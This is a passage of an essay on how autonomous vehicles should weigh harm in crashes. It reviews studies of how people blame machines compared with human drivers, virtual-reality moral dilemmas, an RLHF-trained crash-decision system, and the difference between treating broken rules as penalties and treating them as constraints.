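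Driving style is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A human driver who waves others through is probably also careful around cyclists, because the same concern for people produces both habits. But a manufacturer could program smooth braking and polite merging, which passengers and other drivers notice, while setting a narrow passing distance that few people would measure.

The weights in the cost function may be a better equivalent of character. They determine how much extra risk the vehicle will impose on a cyclist to save its passenger a few seconds, and they apply wherever it drives. Someone who learned that a company had given cyclists' safety very little weight might reasonably call the vehicle selfish, though the criticism would really be of the company. People do seem to assign blame beyond the software. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed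 for crashes*, people tend to blame the person in the driver's seat of a partly automated car, but shift responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when that person cannot override the car.

People might judge Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking by more than the injuries it was likely to cause. A harm calculation would count those injuries but leave out the fact that the company accepted the danger to reduce false alarms.

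### The same act by a person and a machine

People may not judge vehicles and drivers by the same standards. César Hidalgo ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged an event, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator, as the action of either a person or a machine. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, he concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In his statistical model, the perceived wrongness of a machine's action depends almost entirely on how much harm it does. For a person, it depends on harm multiplied by perceived intention, so an accident seems much less wrong than deliberate harm.

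If this is right, the large effect of character may mostly disappear when software is driving, and a planner that minimised harm would do what people expect of it. A 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and others is consistent with this. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that participants expected a robot, more than a person, to sacrifice one life to save four.

People rated an autonomous vehicle's actions in fatal crashes as less justifiable, on average, than a human driver's in two experiments by Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), reported in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*. Participants saw crashes in which either a human driver or an autonomous vehicle had killed the person inside the car or the pedestrians ahead, and rated the action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human driver's actions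 averaged 3.64 and the vehicle's 3.18. In the second, with 755, they averaged 3.39 and 2.86. Calling the vehicle's driving system "Alina" raised its average to 3.11.

Participants preferred actions that saved more lives, and this preference was about equally strong for human drivers and vehicles. The second experiment covered six situations, with one, two or five pedestrians who either lived or died. In all six, the human driver scored between 0.47 and 0.56 points higher than the unnamed vehicle. Because the gap was similar whatever the vehicle did, it reflects a general dislike of machines killing people rather than a demand that they count lives more strictly.

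*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) found signs that people object to an AI system making a moral decision even before they know what it decided. The study's 269 participants read about a car on a cliff road that would either hit two pedestrians or go over the edge with its driver. They rated how permissible it was for the decision-maker to decide, giving a human driver 4.00 out of 5 and an AI system 2.27. After they learned the decision, the ratings moved to 3.50 and 2.65. The gap halved, which suggests that much of the original objection was to letting a machine decide at all.

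Other research on blame is divided. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers however hard the situation was. But Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, and that being a machine made no difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) points out that whether people blame the machine more or less depends on the comparison. For example, when a person and an automated system share control of a car and both make mistakes, people blame the system less than the person.

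A harm total can't represent a preference about who causes the harm. But if people rate a vehicle half a point lower whichever way it steers, the ranking of its options stays the same, so the preference gives a planner no reason to choose a different trajectory. It does give a government reason to expect more anger after a robotaxi crash than after an ordinary one.

### What people do in virtual reality

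Written stories may also be a poor guide to what people would do in a real car. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers that used immersive simulations of moral dilemmas. In one experiment on the footbridge case, 20 per cent of the people who read about it thought pushing the man was acceptable, and 10 per cent said they would do it. Of those who faced the choice in virtual reality, with ten seconds to decide, 70 per cent pushed him. A larger repeat of the experiment gave a similar result.

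A consequentialist could argue that people drop their objection to using someone as a means once they can see the five who would otherwise die. Researchers have offered this as one explanation, but when a later team made the harm from doing nothing more vivid, people did not push more often. A simpler reason for caution is that everyone in a headset knows that nobody will die, so a virtual push is much easier than a real one.

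The format seems to matter less in driving dilemmas. One pair of experiments compared written and virtual versions of the same crashes and found only small differences. In both, people mostly tried to reduce total harm and favoured the young. Participants in several virtual studies were also willing to sacrifice themselves for others. In one, about 70 per cent of drivers did so when five to seven pedestrians were in danger.

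People behaved very differently in another experiment, where drivers had only two seconds and poor visibility. Only 43 per cent steered towards one pedestrian instead of five, and only 62.5 per cent avoided the five when the other path was empty. No moral view recommends hitting five people instead of nobody, so the drivers who did so were failing to react in time. A developer who treated recordings of emergency steering as evidence of drivers' values would train the vehicle to repeat their mistakes.

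### A system trained on two people's preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *The Ethical Decision Head*. They built a component that would take over from a vehicle's normal software when braking could no longer prevent a crash. It could keep the vehicle on course or swerve left or right. They wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

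They trained the system through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters saw pairs of responses to a crash and picked the more ethical one. A separate model then learned to give each response a score, R, so that the scores would predict the raters' choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, for instance, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The driving component was then trained on the scenarios, with rewards based mostly on these scores and partly on fixed safety rules.

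The researchers compared the system's choices with the action that would hurt the fewest pedestrians. The two matched in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). In about half of all scenarios, the system chose what the researchers call self-sacrifice, endangering its own vehicle even when that did not minimise casualties. When the researchers replaced the human preferences with a casualty-based reward, the match rate peaked at 90.3 per cent.

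Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the system learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it. The experiment can't support such a general conclusion, because only two people supplied the preferences. Both came from a college population and had never studied the relevant moral theories. The researchers acknowledge that the result may reflect only those two people's views.

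The trained system may not even reflect the raters' preferences accurately. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of them. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would allow swerving right but never left. A caption in the paper attributes part of the problem to the scoring model fitting random noise in the preferences, which seems likely with so few raters.

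The experiment illustrates a problem with learning from preferences. The scoring model learns which response people pick but not why, so it would treat a considered objection to harming a bystander, admiration for heroism and a careless click the same way. Adding more raters would reduce the noise, but someone would still have to decide which of these the vehicle should copy.

### Broken rules as costs

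A consequentialist can reply that designers can keep the calculation and count broken rules, betrayed trust and unfairness as harms alongside injuries, if people care about them. Philosophers call this consequentialising. Pflanzer and colleagues similarly propose giving the agent, the deed and the consequence numerical values between 0 and 1, each with its own weight.

Moral judgement weighs trust as well as outcomes. Suppose a vehicle displays a light that means it will wait, and a pedestrian starts to cross. The planner then calculates that pulling away would save time at very little risk. The pedestrian's chance of injury might be the same as if there had been no light, but moving off would be worse because she relied on the signal. A designer could add a penalty for moving off after signalling, and the vehicle would then usually wait.

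The psychological evidence is somewhat hard to fit into a simple sum. In the 2025 study, a good outcome raised a good driver's rating by about 2.1 points but a bad driver's by only 0.8. Designers could handle this with a more complicated formula. Deciding what rule-keeping is worth would be harder. In written stories, its effect was large and positive in one study but negative in the next, and a designer who relied on the second result would reward the vehicle for running stop signs.

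A penalty also differs from a constraint. The Ethical Decision Head has an optional term, which its designers call Kantian, that subtracts 100 points for any swerve that injures someone. They set the penalty higher than any reward the system could earn so that it would never choose such a swerve. But this works only while nothing else in the formula gets as large. If each injured person also took away 10 points, the vehicle would swerve into one person on the pavement to avoid injuring twelve in its lane, because swerving would lose 110 points and staying would lose 120.

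| People hit in the lane | Cost of staying | Cost of swerving | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 110 | Stay | Stay |
| 12 | 120 | 110 | Swerve | Stay |

With 12 people in the lane, the penalty is no longer large enough to protect the person on the pavement. Raising it to 1,000 would protect that person until there were 102 people in the lane. A constraint rules out the swerve however many people are there.

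Many people who believe in moral constraints would still accept breaking one to save enough lives, perhaps a thousand. If the threshold were 12 people, the constraint would make the vehicle in this example behave exactly as the penalty does. Consequentialists can therefore reproduce more of ordinary morality than critics sometimes admit.

Penalising broken rules still leaves a difference between a planner and some moral views, because the total penalty is lowest when the fewest rules are broken, whoever breaks them. A company controlling a whole fleet could reduce that total by driving one vehicle onto a pavement to stop two others from doing the same elsewhere. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and contrasted it with treating rights as limits on what each agent may do. If rights are such limits, hitting a pedestrian who has a right not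 to be hit violates that right, even if it prevents two similar collisions.

The main problem for the expected-harm view is how to justify the size of a penalty such as 100. No crash record shows how many injuries are as bad as driving at someone who was safe. Minimising harm was attractive because designers could avoid taking a position on such questions. Once they add penalties for betrayal and unfairness, they have to settle the moral dispute to choose the size of each penalty, even though the vehicle still minimises a number.

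### Rules as a way of reducing harm

Consequentialists can also argue, without introducing special penalties, that vehicles should follow rules because doing so reduces harm in the long run. Other people rely on these rules when deciding what to do. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because cars normally stop there, and a vehicle that made an exception whenever it calculated that this would reduce harm would be dangerous to walk in front of.

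Rules also protect against errors. In an invented example, a planner would cross a solid line on 1,000 occasions because it estimates that crossing would reduce harm. It is right 950 times, and each of those crossings prevents 0.01 units of harm, or 9.5 in total. The other 50 times, it has failed to detect an oncoming motorcyclist, and each crossing adds 0.5 units, or 25 in total. The vehicle would do less harm by never crossing the line, even though its estimates are right 95 per cent of the time.

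This is a strong argument for most traffic rules, and developers could test it by comparing policies in simulation, provided the simulated people learned to expect what the vehicles did. It may also partly explain why people care about a driver's character. A considerate driver is likely to hurt fewer people over the years than a cruel one, so someone who rates the cruel driver lower for the same trip may be thinking partly about later trips. The Agent-Deed-Consequence studies can't separate that concern from disapproval of cruelty for its own sake.

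But the argument makes the rule depend on the error rate. If better sensors cut the mistakes from 50 to 10 in 1,000, crossing the line would prevent 9.9 units of harm and cause 5, so by this argument the vehicle should cross it. That seems right for a line painted on a road, but it is less convincing for a rule against steering at someone on the pavement, because that person's objection to being hit doesn't get weaker as the vehicle's predictions improve.

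A long-run calculation does not always favour a rule that protects bystanders. It might favour swerving into one pedestrian whenever that would save five. A consequentialist can answer that people would then be afraid to walk near roads, and that this fear is a harm. But the swerves might be so rare that hardly anyone knew about the policy. There would then be little fear to count against it, and the pedestrian would lose their protection because the public hadn't noticed.

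### Judgements a planner should not copy

Some factors that influence moral judgement may deserve to be left out of a harm total. Mbrice and colleagues attribute their raters' choices partly to omission bias, a tendency to judge harm more severely when it results from action than from inaction, even if acting would reduce the total harm. Human drivers have some excuse for doing nothing in an emergency, since they may have frozen or had no time to think, but a company that decides years in advance that its vehicles will stay on course does not have that excuse.

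But calling the preference a bias can assume what is in dispute. Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy against the casualty-minimising answer, so they would have counted a rater who refused on principle to steer at a bystander as mistaken. Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help gives that rater a serious reason to refuse.

A different case can help separate the reason from the bias. Suppose a vehicle is about to hit five people standing in its lane, and turning slightly would make it hit only two of them. Turning saves three people and endangers nobody who was safe before. Staying on course would protect nobody, so a planner should ignore a preference for it. If turning would instead hit two people on the pavement, staying on course would protect them, and a designer can't dismiss the preference as an error without first rejecting the moral view behind it.

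Moral luck is easier to deal with. If two vehicles pass a parked van at the same speed and a child runs out in front of only one, people will blame that vehicle more, even though both made the same decision on the same evidence. Developers should judge the decision by how it turns out over thousands of simulated trips, which is already how they train a policy.

A reasonable human judgement about self-sacrifice can become a bad rule for a machine. People admire a driver who steers into a wall to spare a pedestrian, and many participants in virtual driving experiments chose to do so. That driver gives up their own life, but a vehicle trained to imitate the choice would give up the life of a passenger who may never have agreed to it.
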